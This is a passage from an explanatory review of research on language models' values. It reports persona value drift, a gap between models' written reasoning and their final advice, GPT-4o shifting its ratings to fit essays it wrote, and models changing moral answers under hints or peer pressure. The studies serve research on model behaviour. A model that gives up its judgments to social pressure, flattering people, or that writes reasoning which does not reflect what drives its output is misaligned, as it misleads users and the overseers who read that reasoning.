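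Across the whole population, the share of characters with moderate values on both scales fell from 19.8 per cent in the original sample to 13.0 per cent by the end with GPT-4o, 7.7 per cent with Gemini and 6.6 per cent with Gemma. The share who were both traditional and focused on survival rose from 10.3 per cent to 18.4, 37.2 and 39.2 per cent respectively. Much of this difference was present almost from the start, so a researcher who saw only the starting profiles and the final result might wrongly conclude that talking to strangers makes moderate people traditional and focused on survival.

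The characters expressed their assigned values less accurately when they were described in more detail. In a smaller test with 82 characters, Atif and colleagues removed age, religion, occupation and other personal details and kept only the assigned values. GPT-4o then expressed those values correctly for 71 per cent of the characters, compared with 44 per cent in the main experiment. With those details included, the model may have been playing a stereotype of, say, an elderly farmer instead of the particular farmer in the survey. Another model judged which values the characters expressed, so all these percentages are approximate.

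### Reasoning that does not reach the action

The idea that an intelligent machine would correct its goals assumes that its reflection would affect what it does. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested that link with 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. A model first stated which of Schwartz's ten values it would encourage in each situation. It then gave advice, either immediately or after writing out four steps of reasoning, and a separate pair of models judged which values the advice encouraged. A score of 1 would mean that the advice always fitted the stated values, while labels picked at random scored about 0.3. On a shared sample of 500 situations, the results were:

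| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Reasoning lowered the match in three of the four models. In GPT-4o, values such as power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training had taught the model to leave out advice that sounds selfish. Having a second system check and rewrite the final advice helped more than correcting the reasoning did.

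The gap resembles the one between ethicists' opinions about eating meat and what they ate for dinner, but the cause must be different, because GPT-4o has no appetite. The experiment shows that a written chain of reasoning is a poor guide to which values will shape the result. It doesn't show that the reasoning made the advice worse, because the scores count every departure from the first statement as a failure, even if the model sensibly changed its mind after thinking about the case.

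### Does GPT-4o justify itself?

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried the classic self-justification experiments on GPT-4o. They asked it to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or on an unrelated subject. They then asked it to rate Putin as a leader, telling it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. Its ratings still moved strongly toward the position it had argued.

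That alone proves little, because a language model tends to continue in the tone of whatever it has just read. So in a second experiment, with 900 essays, Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o half the time that it could freely choose which essay to write, while hinting at the one they needed. Ratings after positive and negative essays differed by 4.2 standard deviations when it had this apparent choice and by 3.2 when it did not. Differences in essay quality did not explain the larger effect.

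Cummins and colleagues object in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that an essay's slant shifts GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who wrote it, so we need not assume the model has anything like a self to justify. Lehr and colleagues reply in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that new data undermine this evidence, and that they never claimed the model was sentient. The objection explains the basic shift well, but not why the shift is larger when the model is given an apparent choice.

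Imitation could explain that too. In the replication with 39 laboratories, reminding students that they could refuse made no detectable difference to their attitudes. GPT-4o therefore behaved more like the people described in psychology textbooks than like the students in the largest test. Its training data presumably included those textbooks, and it may have learned from them how someone who has made a free choice is supposed to feel afterwards. Researchers could check this by testing the model for an effect that occurs in people but that nobody had published when the model was trained.

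### Moral arguments and moral pressure

If a model has moral opinions, one can also ask whether good arguments change them more than bad ones do. Most of the recent work tests something cruder. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without giving any reason for it. They compared hints that pointed towards the correct answer with hints that pointed away from it:

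selectivity = share of wrong answers that helpful hints corrected ÷ share of right answers that misleading hints spoiled

A ratio above 1 means the model follows good hints more often than bad ones. The ratio averaged 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral questions, where the models followed good and bad hints about equally. Asking the models to reason first made them more likely to follow either kind.

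This result may reflect a flawed test rather than moral blindness. Before any hint, the models chose the "correct" moral answer from two options 50.3 per cent of the time, which is about chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the answer key, it has no basis for telling a helpful hint from a misleading one, so the ratio will be close to 1. Even GPT-4o scored only 48.6 per cent, which suggests a problem with the questions or their format. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) also reports effects specific to moral reasoning, but it compares 78 moral dilemmas with only 17 factual questions.

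Kim and Flanigan's more secure finding is that models often change a moral answer for no stated reason. Misleading hints changed 37 per cent of the moral answers that had matched the answer key. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), models also gave up their opinions once enough of their peers disagreed. The threshold was above 70 per cent of peers for Gemini 1.5 Flash and between 40 and 50 per cent for GPT-4o mini. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models' verdicts were fairly stable under superficial changes of wording but depended heavily on whose point of view the story was told from.

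A change of opinion does not necessarily affect what a model does next. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tested whether persuading a model about one topic changes its behavior in a later, unrelated task. In one comparison, which used GPT-4.1-nano for web research, persuaded and unpersuaded runs looked similar on most measures. The paper's test with moral questions covered only two scenarios and one task, too few to support firm conclusions.

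None of these experiments shows a moral argument having a lasting effect on a model. To test for one, researchers could let a model write its conclusion into its own system prompt, as in Stroganov's study, and then give it new cases without repeating the argument. A stricter test would be to retrain the model on its own conclusions and check whether its behavior changed along with its answers.

### The closest human parallels

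The models mostly change in the less reflective ways that people do. They give way to a majority, carry on as their predecessors did, and describe their aims to fit their recent behaviour. The coding agents come closest to people who revise a practice by standards they already hold. Comments that appealed to privacy or security swayed them, while similar comments that appealed to convenience or speed mostly failed. The agents got their standards from training, much as a Quaker got his from his upbringing.

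Moral insight would be hard to recognise in any of these models, because their training text covers nearly everything that people have ever cared about. A model that began to defend the interests of insects could be drawing on people who have already done so. The models in these experiments were also trained to be helpful assistants, so when they reflect and favour honesty, they end up close to the values their developers trained into them. A more informative experiment would train a model to pursue something arbitrary, such as counting grains of sand, and then leave it free to reflect and retrain itself.
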